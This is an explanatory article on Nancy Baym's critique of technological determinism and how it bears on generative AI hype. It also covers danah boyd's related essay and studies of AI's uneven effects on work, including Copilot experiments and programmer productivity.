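# Nancy Baym on AI hype and technological determinism

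## Who is Nancy Baym, and how does she argue against technological determinism?

Nancy Baym (born 1965) is an American communication scholar who studies how people use new communication technologies in their relationships. In much of her work, she argues against technological determinism, the view that a technology's own properties cause social change regardless of how people use it. Baym holds that people respond to each new medium with much the same hopes and fears, and that its effects depend on who uses it, how, and under what conditions. She developed this argument about the internet and has since applied it to generative AI (systems that produce text, images, code or sound on request) and the hype around it. Hype here means public claims about a technology's power, hopeful or fearful, that go beyond the evidence.

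As a child in Urbana, Illinois, in the mid-1970s, Baym stayed after school to chat with strangers over PLATO, an early university computer network. She began research on online groups in 1991 and earned her doctorate at the University of Illinois in 1994. The Berkman Klein Center's *Nancy Baym*, a short biography, credits her with the first PhD dissertation on online community, which became *Tune In, Log On* (2000), a book about soap opera fans. According to Microsoft Research, where she has worked since 2012, she taught at Wayne State University and the University of Kansas, co-founded the Association of Internet Researchers in 1999 and served as its second president. She therefore studies the technology industry while working for one of its largest companies. In *Social Mediator* (2020), a profile by the University of Illinois Alumni Association, she said her role at Microsoft was to "get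 people to think a bit differently."

### Four accounts of technology and society

Baym set out her position in *Personal Connections in the Digital Age*, a 2010 textbook that grew out of a course she had taught for about fifteen years. In the second edition, Baym (2015) compares four accounts of how technology and society affect each other.

Baym argues that determinism dominates popular talk about a medium while it is new. Her modern example is a 2008 essay in *The Atlantic* in which the writer Nick Carr complained that "someone, or something, has been tinkering with my brain" and suspected Google. Carr describes himself as passively changed by something outside him. Baym compares him to Socrates, who in Plato's *Phaedrus* warned that writing would make people forgetful. Some people hold a strong version of determinism, which the sociologist Claude Fischer called "impact-imprint." They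 think a technology stamps its own qualities on its users, so that fast-cut television produces short attention spans. Others hold a milder version, in which people choose sensibly among media (a landline for work, instant messages for friends late at night) but the features of the chosen medium still have direct consequences.

Baym faults determinists for lumping unlike activities together. Many researchers correlate total hours online with loneliness or time spent with family, which treats keeping in touch with one's mother, banking and looking at pornography as a single cause, "The Internet". Baym also takes from the researcher Lynne Markus the point that determinism is oddly optimistic, since anyone who traces a harm to a machine can expect a better machine to remove it. But until somebody builds that machine, people can, under this theory, only submit to the change or give up the technology.

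Baym's historical objection is that people keep making the same few predictions about new technology. The historian David Nye found that nineteenth-century Americans mostly told six stories about it, three utopian and three dystopian. Baym concludes that such talk reveals at least as much about a society as about its machines. If people have voiced the same fear since antiquity, they would probably have voiced it whatever the latest device did, so the fear is weak evidence about the device, though it could still be true. In a passage Baym quotes, Carr thought that writing often did have the effects Socrates feared, but that Socrates had failed to foresee the benefits. Baym allows for this, writing that concerns like Carr's "should not be dismissed."

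The opposite view is the social construction of technology, which holds that people and institutions decide what a technology becomes and what it means. Its proponents look at inventors, investors, competitors, regulators and users. Baym uses text messaging as an example. Her American students used to stare blankly when she mentioned it, although nearly all of them carried mobile phones and people in Asia and Europe had been texting for years. Regulatory and pricing decisions had held texting back in the United States. Around 2005 new phone contracts made texts cheap, and soon some students were texting under their desks instead of listening to her.

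Baym accepts much of this account, but she warns against crediting individual users with too much power when access, price and marketing limit what they can do. A pure constructionist also has little to say about the features of the medium, and Baym thinks nobody can explain the medium's consequences without considering them.

She uses social construction chiefly to explain moral panic, widespread alarm that something new is corrupting people, often the young. She argues that people in a panic shift an anxiety that is hard to face onto a technology that looks easier to control. Her main example is the belief that the internet exposed most young people to sexual predators. Justine Cassell and Meg Cramer analysed US federal crime reports and found that crimes against 12- to 17-year-olds fell by between 46 and 69 percent after 1993–95, the years in which millions of teenagers went online. Most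 sexual crimes against children happen in homes, neighbourhoods, schools and places of worship. Baym acknowledges that some harm occurs online, citing a review by Sonia Livingstone and Peter Smith, who concluded that online aggression, approaches by strangers, sexting or pornography affect about a fifth of adolescents, and that neither exposure nor harm had grown as access spread. The crime figures do not prove that the internet was harmless, because many other things changed in the same years, but they are evidence against the predicted wave of crime. The panic itself also shapes how children use the technology, because parents and legislators respond to it with restrictions.

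Baym's own position, social shaping, lies between the poles. It holds that a technology's features and its social setting together produce its effects. Its central term is "affordance", which means something a technology's features make possible. Baym and the media scholar Jean Burgess studied social shaping on Twitter. Users invented the @-reply, the hashtag and the retweet as typing conventions, and the company then built them into the software. The site's design made the conventions possible, users' habits changed the design, and the new design affected later users.

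In the 1990s, researchers in Britain and Norway added the idea of domestication, the process by which a new technology becomes an ordinary part of daily life. Baym traces it through two American newspaper advice columns, "Ann Landers" and "Dear Abby". In 1995 a reader warned Ann Landers that the internet was "an insidious monster about to pounce on the American people". Others wrote in to defend it, comparing it to fire, knives, parks and the telephone. By 1998 Landers had decided that the internet was no more a killer of marriages than television had been. When someone wrote in 2004 about a fiancé who had placed a personal ad on a dating site, the columnist discussed the fiancé's idea of marriage and did not mention the internet. The letters are good evidence of how people's explanations changed, but they cannot show whether the internet broke up fewer marriages in 2004 than in 1995.

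Baym states that her book "adheres to social shaping and domestication perspectives." She concludes from these perspectives that even someone who knew every influence at the start could not predict precisely what their interaction would produce. Nobody at Orkut, an American social network site, could have predicted from its design that Brazilians and later Indians would dominate it.

### Seven concepts for comparing media

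A middle position can easily become vague, so Baym uses seven concepts to describe what a medium lets people do. "We can't talk about consequences if we can't articulate capabilities," she writes.

| Concept | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Interactivity | How far a medium lets people respond to one another, to a machine or to a text | Arguing with a partner by phone is social interaction; choosing a ringtone on the same phone is only technical interaction |
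| Temporal structure | Whether people communicate in real time (synchronously) or with delays (asynchronously) | A phone call needs both people at once; voicemail waits |
| Social cues | How much a medium conveys about setting, meaning and identity | Video chat conveys faces, voices and part of a room, but no touch or smell |
| Storage | How far messages endure on servers or devices | An email stays on a company's backups; a spoken remark is gone |
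| Replicability | How easily people can copy a message | The recipient of a nasty email can forward it |
| Reach | The size of audience a medium can attain or support | One keystroke can send a message to thousands; a group phone call has room for only a few |
| Mobility | How far people can communicate regardless of where they are | A driver in a traffic jam can ring home on a mobile phone but not on a landline |

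The concepts help describe a medium's benefits and drawbacks together. Asynchronous media let very large groups keep a conversation going and give people time to plan how they present themselves, but a sender may wait a long time for an answer or never get one. Synchronous media feel more immediate and personal. They also force people to align their schedules, and they become unmanageable in large groups, which is why hosts keep dinner parties small.

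None of the seven is simply a property of the hardware, so Baym has to look at how people use a medium even to describe it. People sometimes answer emails so fast that the exchange works like live chat, and a poor connection delays instant messages. Sheizaf Rafaeli and Fay Sudweeks, two of the researchers Baym draws on, treat interactivity as something people do with a technology to varying degrees.

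Baym holds that digital media neither save nor ruin us but "are changing the ways we relate to others and ourselves," as Franklin (2011) quotes from the first edition of her book in *Review of Nancy Baym's Personal Connections in the Digital Age*. Reviewers have sometimes made her sound more dismissive of technology's effects than she is. In a favourable review of the same edition, *Personal Connections in the Digital Age* (2010), the Times Higher Education reviewer took the research to show that "fundamentally little has changed." Baym names many changes. Mobile phones free people from fixed places and make them answerable to others at all hours. Stored digital traces permit surveillance on a previously unimagined scale. In a University of Illinois Alumni Association profile, she credited the internet with helping people stay in touch with larger circles for longer, and with letting queer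 and transgender children learn that there were others like them.

Her favourite metaphor for this is the funhouse mirror, which makes some things look huge and others small. In a Microsoft Research (2018) podcast interview, she added that "nothing entirely new is reflected that never existed before." That claim is stronger than her book requires and harder to defend. In the book, she writes that the telegraph allowed real-time communication across long distances for the first time. The two statements are compatible if a medium can be new while what people want from one another stays the same. But a large enough change of scale can matter as much as a new kind of behaviour, and the metaphor gives no way to tell when it does.

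### The telephone and the Atlantic cable

The historical example that best shows how Baym argues is the telephone, which she discusses in the same interview. She told Microsoft Research that when the telephone was new, people worried it would draw users, especially women, out of social life. They feared women would chat on the phone all day and "would stop voting." She laughed and said people now talk about mobile phones in much the same way. The interviewer, Gretchen Huizinga, brought up the term "moral panic" for the reaction.

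Baym named no source for the fear about voting. Alexander Graham Bell patented the telephone in 1876, but American women had no nationwide right to vote until 1920, so the fear in that form is very unlikely to date from the invention. The telephone fears in her book are better supported. They concern sociability, and she takes them largely from two histories, Fischer's *America Calling* and Carolyn Marvin's *When Old Technologies Were New*. Critics thought that calls would replace visits and sustain only a semblance of real relations. They feared "irregular courtship" with people outside the community, and friendships across lines of age, class and race. A 1927 *New Yorker* cartoon mocked empty talk by showing a rich woman on a couch asking her caller to hold the line while she tries to think what is on her mind. Enthusiasts, by contrast, expected the telephone to bring people closer, build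 communities and relieve loneliness.

The seven concepts help to explain why the telephone provoked these reactions. A call was interactive and synchronous, so it could compete with a visit. It carried a voice without a face or a setting, which made it easy to call the contact unreal and hard for a family to judge who was on the line. Baym accepts that these features had real consequences, but she stresses that people in different positions saw the same consequence differently. For example, ordinary New Yorkers began to ring the mayor regularly, simply because they could. They might have welcomed this as a share in government, while members of the elite saw it as an intrusion.

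The fear about women and voting also assumes that time on the phone comes out of time for public life, which researchers can test. Baym disputes the broader idea that one kind of communication displaces another. In 2015 she told Thomas, in *Baym updates 'Personal Connections' with new research insights*, that people tend to assume any contact online must replace contact in person, whereas research mostly finds that in close relationships the two add to each other. Her own research found that people in more intimate relationships use more media to communicate. The closest evidence on civic life concerns later devices. Ellcessor (2011), in *Personal connections in the digital age, by Nancy Baym*, a journal review, reports that Baym presents findings in which internet and mobile phone users are slightly more engaged in civic and political life than non-users. This is evidence against a simple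 withdrawal from public life, but it is a correlation that wealth and education may partly explain. Baym cites figures from a 2013 phone survey by the Pew Internet & American Life Project showing that richer and better educated Americans were more likely to use the internet, and such people tend to vote more anyway. Ellcessor also objects that the book takes a largely American view. This objection applies to the telephone material, because a pattern in American reactions may not hold elsewhere.

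New technologies regularly inspire hopes as well as fears. Supp-Montgomerie's *Making a World for America* (2013) recounts that when engineers completed a telegraph line between Ireland and Newfoundland in August 1858, Americans heard on all sides that distance was no more and that peace was imminent. One admirer, in a tribute from Tom Standage's *The Victorian Internet* reproduced on the blog Everything Is Miscellaneous, called the transatlantic cable a "herald of peace" and a living bond between the severed parts of the human family. Slate's description of its podcast episode *A Little Less Conversation*, on which Baym was a guest, compares that hope with the belief that Facebook would turn everyone into friends. In her book, Baym writes about how the telegraph shocked people who, after millennia of talking face to face, could suddenly collapse time and space.

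However, Baym described the general pattern herself when Thomas asked her whether translation software would make social change easier to predict. She replied that one could safely predict only the reactions. Some people would hope for an end to barriers and hatred, others would fear dehumanisation and polarisation, and the truth would be "a messy middle ground" in which different people used the technology differently, with different results.

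### Corporate power

In *Nancy K. Baym, Personal Connections in the Digital Age*, a journal review of the book's first edition, Zaidi (2015) argues that Baym gives users too much credit. In Zaidi's view, corporate imperatives, more than "individual pluck and initiative", determine the uses of technology. Zaidi's example is American television, which held ample educational promise until broadcasters filled it with commercials, an outcome viewers did not choose in any strong sense. Zaidi also faults Baym for leaving out net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike, because without it cable companies could favour commercial content over online communities.

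The second edition largely answers this objection. In it, Baym notes that taxpayers financed much of the early internet, while the owners of today's platforms turn personal connections into a commodity and use secret algorithms to decide who sees which message. Investors decide which inventions get money. Her texting story is also a case of corporate power, since her students' habits changed when the pricing plans did. Social shaping can account for all of this because its proponents count institutions among the forces involved.

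Baym and Zaidi still disagree about whether a single force dominates the shaping of technology. Zaidi thinks one usually does, while Baym follows the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Judy Wajcman in holding that none does. Historians can settle this only case by case, and the seven concepts give them little help because they describe what a medium can carry, not who owns it or how the owner makes money. A researcher could apply them to a public mailing list and a commercial platform, find the two nearly alike, and miss the difference in ownership and profit that matters most to Zaidi.

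Baym moved closer to this subject in her next book, *Playing to the Crowd* (2018), which is about how musicians work to maintain relationships with fans. She told Microsoft Research that commercial markets had co-opted both music and personal communication, and that companies now use advertising to make money from everyday friendly conversation.

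## What has Baym said about generative AI?

Baym has published very little about generative AI alone, and she does not appear to have written a stand-alone essay on AI hype. Most of her published work on the subject is co-written, chiefly the New Future of Work reports, Microsoft's research on how work is changing. She has spoken at several events since 2024, including a symposium on AI, but the organisers' public programmes and summaries contain no argument of hers about generative AI. Anyone who describes her personal view of it is therefore mostly extending what she wrote about earlier technologies.

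### Talks

The most likely occasion for a statement by Baym on generative AI was AI IMPACT, a one-day symposium at the University of Illinois Chicago on 24 October 2024. The programme, UIC's *LAS Faculty Research Symposium* (2024), lists a 25-minute plenary conversation between Baym and Steve Jones, without a title or abstract. Jones is a communication scholar who co-founded the Association of Internet Researchers with Baym and edited books that included her early work on online community. If the conversation went ahead as planned, the two almost certainly discussed AI, but the programme does not record what either of them said.

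The organisers wrote the opening passage of the same programme, though a reader could easily mistake it for Baym's. They observe that AI invites hopes and fears, and that people often discuss it in binaries "between utopia and dystopia". They ask whether AI will alter what it means to be human, and answer, "Only if we permit it to do so." This answer goes further than Baym does, because it makes the outcome a matter of human permission. That is close to the social construction of technology, a view that Baym accepts only in part.

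UIC's printed biography of Baym is closer to her position. It describes her as studying how new technologies become part of people's lives, a process that in turn "reshapes existing technologies and leads to new ones." This summarizes social shaping and domestication, but it describes her research in general and is not a claim about AI.

Ten days before the Chicago event, Baym was due to give the keynote at a workshop on music recommender systems, software that suggests songs to listeners. The workshop met in Bari, Italy, on 14 October 2024, according to Ferraro, Porcaro and colleagues (2024), in *Proceedings of the 2nd Music Recommender Systems Workshop 2024*. The workshop's *Program* lists her talk as "Music as Communication". Many recommender systems use machine learning, but they choose among existing songs rather than generate new ones. The title suggests a talk in line with *Playing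 to the Crowd*, her book on musicians and their fans, and is not evidence of a view on generative AI.

Baym's most recent listed talk was for the Association of Internet Researchers (AoIR) on 26 May 2026. AoIR (2026) announced a 30-minute online lecture followed by 30 minutes of questions, but gave no topic beyond Baym herself. AoIR (2026) later reported in *2026 AoIR Legacy Lecture Series* that she had talked about her own research, the association's past and how the field has changed. That report doesn't mention AI, although AoIR's summary of its April roundtable on research methods does. This is weak evidence that AI was not a main theme of Baym's talk, but she may still have discussed it in answer to questions. AoIR makes the recordings available only to members.

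### Posts and papers

Baym also writes on the website of the Social Media Collective, a group of social scientists at Microsoft Research, where AI comes up in her staff notices. In one, she advertised a 12-week internship for a doctoral student to study how organisations adopt Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. The intern would work with both her group and the user researchers for Viva, a Microsoft product group. In another, she welcomed Spencer Kaplan, a Yale anthropologist writing an ethnography of AI researchers and engineers in the San Francisco Bay Area. He had spent time in a start-up building AI agents and in an AI safety lab.

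The notices show that her group treats the adoption of AI, and the culture of the people who build it, as subjects for social research, which fits her approach. But a company that sells Copilot has commercial reasons to study its adoption, so the choice of topic reveals little about what Baym expects the research to find. Baym does not argue a case in her notices about AI, although she has done so elsewhere on the same site. In a post called "#RIPTwitter", written as users mourned Twitter under its new owner, she asked what exactly "the Twitter that is dying" was.

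Baym's other pages don't include a statement on generative AI either. In a third-party copy of her feed on the social network Bluesky, her posts from early 2026 are about other subjects. The list of publications on her own site (Baym, *Papers*) includes nothing on AI, but it stops at 2017 and omits even her later books, so it cannot show whether she has written about AI since. Her Microsoft Research profile features her 2018 podcast interview and a webinar with Jean Burgess on "platform biography", their method for tracing how a social media platform's culture, politics and governance change over time. Burgess and Baym designed the method for people without inside access to the company, and they present it as usable on other platforms and apps. A researcher could try it on a chatbot, recording how the company changed the product as users found new purposes for it, but the results would not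 be Baym's own opinion.

### Which claims about AI are hers?

There are four claims about generative AI that Baym does not explicitly make in the talks, posts and papers described above. They are easy to attribute to her because they resemble things she has said about the internet or the telephone.

| Claim about AI | What Baym has said about earlier technologies | Standing as her view of generative AI |
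|---|---|---|
| Talk about AI repeats talk about the internet | People greet each new medium with much the same hopes and fears | Inferred, with good support |
| AI's outcomes are not inevitable | Even full knowledge of the starting influences would not allow a precise prediction | Inferred, with good support |
| Context decides AI's effects | A technology's features and its social setting together produce its effects | Inferred, but the wording leaves out the technology's features |
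| Fears of human extinction distract from other harms | Nothing equivalent | Unsupported |

The closest Baym has come to an explicit statement is her 2015 answer about translation software, which is a form of AI but not a chatbot. Seven years before ChatGPT, she said that only people's reactions to the software were safe to predict, which combines her claims that reactions repeat and that outcomes are open. It is reasonable to expect her to think the same of chatbots, but this is an inference. She developed her theory for technologies that carry messages between people, as translation software does, whereas a chatbot composes its own replies.

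In her 2018 interview with Microsoft Research, Baym said that social media gave people "work that never, ever ends", because someone drinking coffee on a Sunday morning could always turn the moment into a post. She was describing relational labor, her term for the continuing work of building relationships with an audience to earn a living. Suppose a musician gets a chatbot to draft the posts. The musician might spend less time on them, or fans might come to expect more posts and rival musicians might supply them, until the time saved was gone. Both results are consistent with Baym's claim about context. A researcher applying that claim would look at fans' expectations, competition and the platform's rules, but could not predict from it which result will occur.

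Of the views attributed to Baym, the one about extinction is the least safe to assume. Even if she regards many fears about technology as moral panics, it does not follow that she regards the fear of extinction as one. Her case against the panic over online predators rested on crime figures as well as on the resemblance to older fears, and no comparable figures exist for an event that could happen only once. Calling the fear of extinction a distraction is also different from calling it false, since a well-founded fear can draw attention from other problems. The claim that it distracts people needs evidence that attention to extinction reduces attention to other harms, which Baym's work on earlier media does not address.

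### danah boyd's argument about AI

Baym's former colleague danah boyd, who researches technology and society and spells her name in lower case, has made an explicit argument of this kind. She belonged to the Social Media Collective, and in 2012 she and Baym co-edited a journal issue on how social media change what it means to be public. In a 2022 profile by the ACM, a professional society for computing, boyd complained, before the excitement over chatbots, that zealots and critics alike "tend to believe technology is at the center of everything." Like Baym, she came to this view partly by studying panics about young people online, especially over bullying and predation.

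In January 2024, boyd applied the argument to AI in *Resisting Deterministic Thinking* (boyd, 2024). She had just returned from three months mostly offline and found people declaring that programmers were obsolete or needed more than ever, and that language models would destroy democracy or free everyone from drudgery. She defines determinism as "if x, then y", the belief that doing one thing makes a particular outcome inevitable. By this definition, an optimist who says social media will connect the world is as much a determinist as a pessimist who says it will destroy democracy.

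Much of the essay concerns why people talk this way. Investors want confident predictions in a sales pitch, and boyd adds that the National Science Foundation, which funds American research, wants them too. Critics benefit from alarming predictions, which appeal to funders and make good opinion pieces, but the optimists usually have more money and power. Baym explains recurring fears mainly through the anxieties a society already has, whereas boyd asks who profits from a prediction. Boyd's account better explains a corporate announcement, and Baym's a letter to an advice column. Neither explanation shows that a prediction is false, because people can have a financial or emotional reason to say something true.

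Instead of determinism, boyd proposes thinking in probabilities. She rejects the idea that any future is possible, and argues that a new technology makes some futures easier to reach and others harder, by an amount that depends on the setting. A bridge between two large cities changes more than a bridge to nowhere. Chemotherapy helps some patients far more than others, so a good doctor chooses a treatment for the particular patient, watches what happens and adjusts. Similarly, she wants people who predict that AI will disrupt an industry to help build ways to observe whether it does. In early 2024 she saw few such arrangements outside the sciences. *We Need an Interventionist Mindset*, a later essay, develops the medical comparison, arguing that people should treat a technology as an intervention that may have side effects and that they must evaluate and revise, rather than as a solution.

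The comparison has two weaknesses. First, doctors can estimate a drug's effects by comparing patients who have taken it with patients who have not, but a whole society adopts AI only once, and there is no copy of that society without AI to compare it with. boyd partly recognises this difficulty when she asks how anyone could do the same thing "at scale". Second, watching and adjusting works when an early mistake leaves time for a correction, but it might not work for irreversible harms, such as the most extreme dangers people attribute to AI.

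Her definition of determinism also covers less than her tone suggests. She objects to certainty, so someone who argues that AI will *probably* eliminate many programming jobs is not a determinist by her definition. She writes that "both the best case and worst case scenarios could happen", so readers cannot use the essay to dismiss either.

She even defends some deterministic talk. Lisa Messeri and Janet Vertesi, who studied scientists and engineers at NASA, coined the word "projectories" for the way teams project their present work into a planned future. Such stories help people cooperate on long missions and cope with unstable funding. At NASA, tight budgets and political pressure limit these stories. boyd thinks the big AI companies face fewer constraints, and that outsiders can most easily constrain them by damaging their reputations. Opponents of AI development, many of them AI researchers,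 therefore tell dark stories in reply. She finds the resulting frenzy harmful, but she sees the dark stories as an attempt to restrain powerful companies, a more sympathetic reading than calling them a distraction.

Baym's view of prediction is compatible with boyd's. Baym denies that anyone can foresee precisely what a technology will do, and boyd insists that some outcomes are more likely than others. In practice, boyd's view gives people a reason to compare risks and prepare for the more likely ones, although she offers no method for estimating the probabilities. Her argument also depends less on history. Baym relies heavily on the similarity between reactions to old and new media, while boyd's argument would hold even if AI were unlike any earlier technology, because overconfidence is a fault in a forecast about any technology.

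Baym and boyd differ more over what to examine first. Baym begins with what a medium lets people do. In her mid-2026 post *New Paper Alert (plus a fun talk involving youth + AI)*, about a new joint paper, boyd wrote that "we won't create accountability by futzing with the technical affordances" and directed readers to political and economic agendas instead. She was writing about how to hold the makers of technology responsible, a narrower question than how a technology affects its users. Describing what a chatbot can do is still useful for the broader question, but it doesn't show who decided to release the chatbot or who earns money from it.

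## What does research on AI at work show about labor and uneven effects?

Baym's most detailed study of work is about musicians. In 2009, when record sales had been falling for years, she spoke at MIDEM, a music trade show in Cannes. Speakers there told musicians that if they used social media to connect with their audiences, the audiences would pay. The musicians had more basic questions, such as whether they really had to use all the sites and what to post. In *Playing to the Crowd*, Baym (2018) compares the advice to telling someone who has moved to a new town and has no friends to "connect and engage!"

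### Relational labor

Baym calls the work that this advice creates relational labor. Besides posting, musicians have to learn each new platform, work out what their listeners want from them and decide how much of their private lives to reveal. A new encounter can upset any of these decisions, so they never finish making them. Baym contrasts this with emotional labor, the sociologist Arlie Hochschild's term for managing one's feelings as part of a job. Musicians deal with the same fans for years and have to invent the rules themselves, whereas a flight attendant calms a frightened passenger once, under an airline's rules.

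Baym interviewed about forty musicians in seven countries. One manager told her that musicians should treat reaching out online "like a full-time job". This work could take time away from music and leisure, although many musicians valued the friendships and recognition it brought. The cellist Zoë Keating said that some listeners bought her album only after getting to know her on Twitter. But Keating had over a million followers largely because a Twitter employee had put her on a list of accounts suggested to new users, an advantage other musicians could not copy. In *Relating to Music and Music Fans*, an interview with Henry Jenkins, Baym called the hope of turning connection into revenue "alchemical". When Microsoft Research asked her in 2018 whether engagement pays, she said that it did for some people some of the time, but "for the masses, reliably, we don't know."

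The promoters counted the sales that a post might bring but not the hours musicians spent on it. Those hours were easy to leave out because nobody paid for them separately. The work also grew as musicians did more of it. Keating said that fans had come to expect her replies and no longer marvelled at them. A reply that had once won a fan's loyalty now only avoided disappointing someone. Social media made replying possible, but falling record sales, the industry's advice and fans' expectations made it a duty.

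These interviews are good evidence of how the work felt, but they cannot show how many hours it took or whether musicians who did more of it earned more. Baym mostly chose people whose careers began before MySpace, the first social network site to spread worldwide. They could compare the periods before and after it, though they may have remembered the earlier one too fondly. The book is not about AI, but its approach suggests asking what new work any tool meant to save labor creates and who has to do it.

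### The New Future of Work reports

Microsoft has published a New Future of Work report every year since 2021. Baym is one of the eleven editors of the latest, *Microsoft New Future of Work Report 2025* by Butler, Jaffe and colleagues, and one of its more than fifty authors. The list of contributors does not credit anyone with particular parts, so the findings should be attributed to the whole group. In April 2026 she and nine colleagues signed a summary for Microsoft Research, *New Future of Work: AI is driving rapid change, uneven benefits*. Both texts mostly review other people's research, so the strength of each finding depends on the original study.

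Giering and Kirchner found that 38 percent of employed respondents in Germany used AI for work. In a large American survey from 2024, Bick and colleagues found that 29.1 percent of men and 23.5 percent of women used generative AI for work. The April article repeats that men use it more, but Butler and colleagues also cite a study of ChatGPT's consumer users, which found that more than 80 percent were male in early 2023 and that the gap had disappeared by 2025. The researchers studied consumer accounts and inferred gender from first names, so their result does not refute the workplace survey. It does show that an adoption gap can close within about two years, so a 2024 figure is a poor guide to 2026.

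Workers who use AI equally well may not benefit equally. Gai and colleagues found that software engineers who used AI received lower competence ratings for identical code, with a penalty of 6 percent for men and 13 percent for women. This strongly supports Baym's emphasis on context, because only the judgement of the person behind the code changed. Reif and colleagues, however, found no gender difference in experiments across several occupations, so the general penalty is better established than the extra penalty for women. Evaluators who had experience with AI imposed a smaller penalty.

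The clearest example of extra work is "workslop", AI-generated material that looks useful but is wrong, incomplete or empty, so the recipient has to correct or redo it. Niederhoffer and colleagues surveyed 1,150 American employees, 40 percent of whom said they had received some in the past month. Respondents estimated that it made up about 15 percent of the content they received. Unlike the relational labor that musicians do themselves, this extra work falls on a colleague of the person who saved time. Surveys that ask only users about time saved will miss the time their colleagues lose. For example, users of ChatGPT's business version told its maker, OpenAI, that they saved 40 to 60 minutes a day. The workslop survey, however, doesn't show how much of the 15 percent is additional, since people also sent one another bad work before AI.

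Microsoft Research reports that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in jobs highly exposed to AI fell by 16 percent relative to similar, less exposed jobs. Large studies have found no clear effect of AI on total unemployment or hours worked. Both results can be true because young people in exposed jobs are a small part of the workforce. Causes other than AI, such as a slump in hiring at technology companies, could explain part of the relative decline.

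### An experiment with Copilot

Surveys cannot easily separate the effect of a tool from the habits of the people who choose it. Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, avoided this problem by assigning the tool at random. Between September 2023 and October 2024, they studied 7,137 workers at 66 large firms. Half received Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into the software they already used for email, documents and meetings. The researchers compared the two groups for six months, using logs that recorded what workers did but not the content of their work.

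Before the experiment, workers spent an average of 11.7 hours a week on email. Access to Copilot cut this by an average of 1.3 hours, counting people who hardly used it. For workers who became regular users because they had access, using it in at least half the weeks, the estimated cut was 3.6 hours, or 31 percent. That estimate is too high if occasional users also saved time, because the whole saving was attributed to regular users. In a later version of the paper, Dillon and colleagues define users more broadly, as the 80 percent of workers who used the tool in the second half of the experiment, and report that they saved two hours a week.

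Access to Copilot was assigned at random, so the fall in email time can be attributed to having the tool. The fall appeared in the first month, before firms had time to reorganise. A companion paper, *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), found that managers mainly read fewer emails, while other staff mainly spent less time on each one.

Copilot use varied widely between firms. Workers with access used it in 6.3 percent of weeks at the firm with the lowest use and 75 percent at the firm with the highest. Dillon and colleagues found that a worker's firm explained about 26 percent of the variation in use, while the worker's earlier habits with email, meetings and documents explained about 12 percent and the firm's industry less than 5 percent. Training or management may account for the differences between firms, but the researchers could not observe either.

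Copilot did not change the time people spent in meetings, although workers used it there more than anywhere else. Dillon and colleagues suggest that people can reorganise an inbox alone but need their colleagues' agreement to shorten a meeting. This explanation fits Baym's view that the social setting limits what a tool does, but the evidence for it is only suggestive. Workers with more colleagues who had Copilot did not change their meetings more than other workers did, but even in that group only 37 percent of close colleagues had it on average.

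Saved time tended to fill up with new work for Baym's musicians, but the experiment also gives a reason not to assume this always happens. In the later version, workers with Copilot spent less time working outside regular hours, and the researchers detected no change in the number or mix of their tasks. However, the researchers followed people for only six months, when few colleagues or managers had adjusted their expectations, and they measured time, not the quality or value of the work.

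### Programmers

Copilot in 2024 mostly summarised and drafted text. Since then, programmers have adopted agents that write and change code on their own. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. Autocomplete, which suggests code as a person types, raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by 40 percent. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the total increase to 140 percent, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180 percent.

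The increase shrank at each step towards a finished product:

| Measure of output | Multiple of earlier output after adopting all three kinds of tool |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (proposed changes for others to review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. The result depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. They estimate it at 0.25, close to zero, where output cannot grow unless both inputs grow. Suppose that code (C) and human effort (H) both start at 1 and count equally. Output is then (½C⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3). If code doubles and effort stays the same, output rises by 21 percent. Unlimited code would raise it by only 26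 percent. The equal weights are only illustrative, but the example shows how the human effort needed to review and release software can limit the gains from even a very powerful tool.

Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces. The number of new apps rose overall, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not. The apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them. Even so, a 30 percent increase in releases is a large effect, and the growth from 40 to 180 percent as tools improved is hard to explain without considering the tools' features.

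*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examined 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at one company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Some of this increase would have happened anyway. The researchers compared developers with colleagues in the same months and attributed a 1.46-fold increase to AI. Two alternative methods gave gains of only about 14 and 18 percent, neither statistically significant at the 5 percent level, although the researchers argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

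The announcement changed little. Output rose when each developer began using AI and kept rising as the developer used it more. The later gains might have come from developers learning, which would support Baym's emphasis on how people use a technology, or from improvements in the AI models. It is impossible to tell which from the company's records, because new models arrived while use was climbing. The setting also clearly mattered. Adoption raised output by 44 percent in code repositories created since 2022, but by an estimated 12 percent in older ones, where the true effect could have been zero.

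The extra code also made more work for reviewers. Pull requests roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer's load doubled. The company responded mainly by automating reviews. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 percent. Human reviewers also commented on fewer of them. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, which is evidence against a sudden fall in quality. It does not measure how hard the code is to maintain or what colleagues no longer learn by reading one another's work.

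This complicates the idea that people will always be the bottleneck. When human reviewers could not keep up, the company gave much of their job to AI. Managers made that choice, but they could do so only because the tools had become capable enough. Better technology can therefore remove a limit that seemed social a year earlier.

Researchers disagree about which programmers benefit most. In Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users*, Daniotti and colleagues report that less experienced programmers used AI for 37 percent of their code and experienced ones for 27 percent, yet only the experienced ones became more productive. A study by He and colleagues found no significant difference between engineers at different seniority levels. The company in that study had unusually generous AI access, and the data run to 2026, whereas Daniotti and colleagues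 estimated gains up to the end of 2024. Either difference could explain the disagreement, so neither result supports a general rule about experience.

### Does AI drive the change?

The title of the April article presents AI as the driver of change, which sounds like the determinism Baym has spent her career opposing. The summary at the top of the article opens with the same claim, so the title isn't just careless wording. But the summary also states that "the future is not predetermined."

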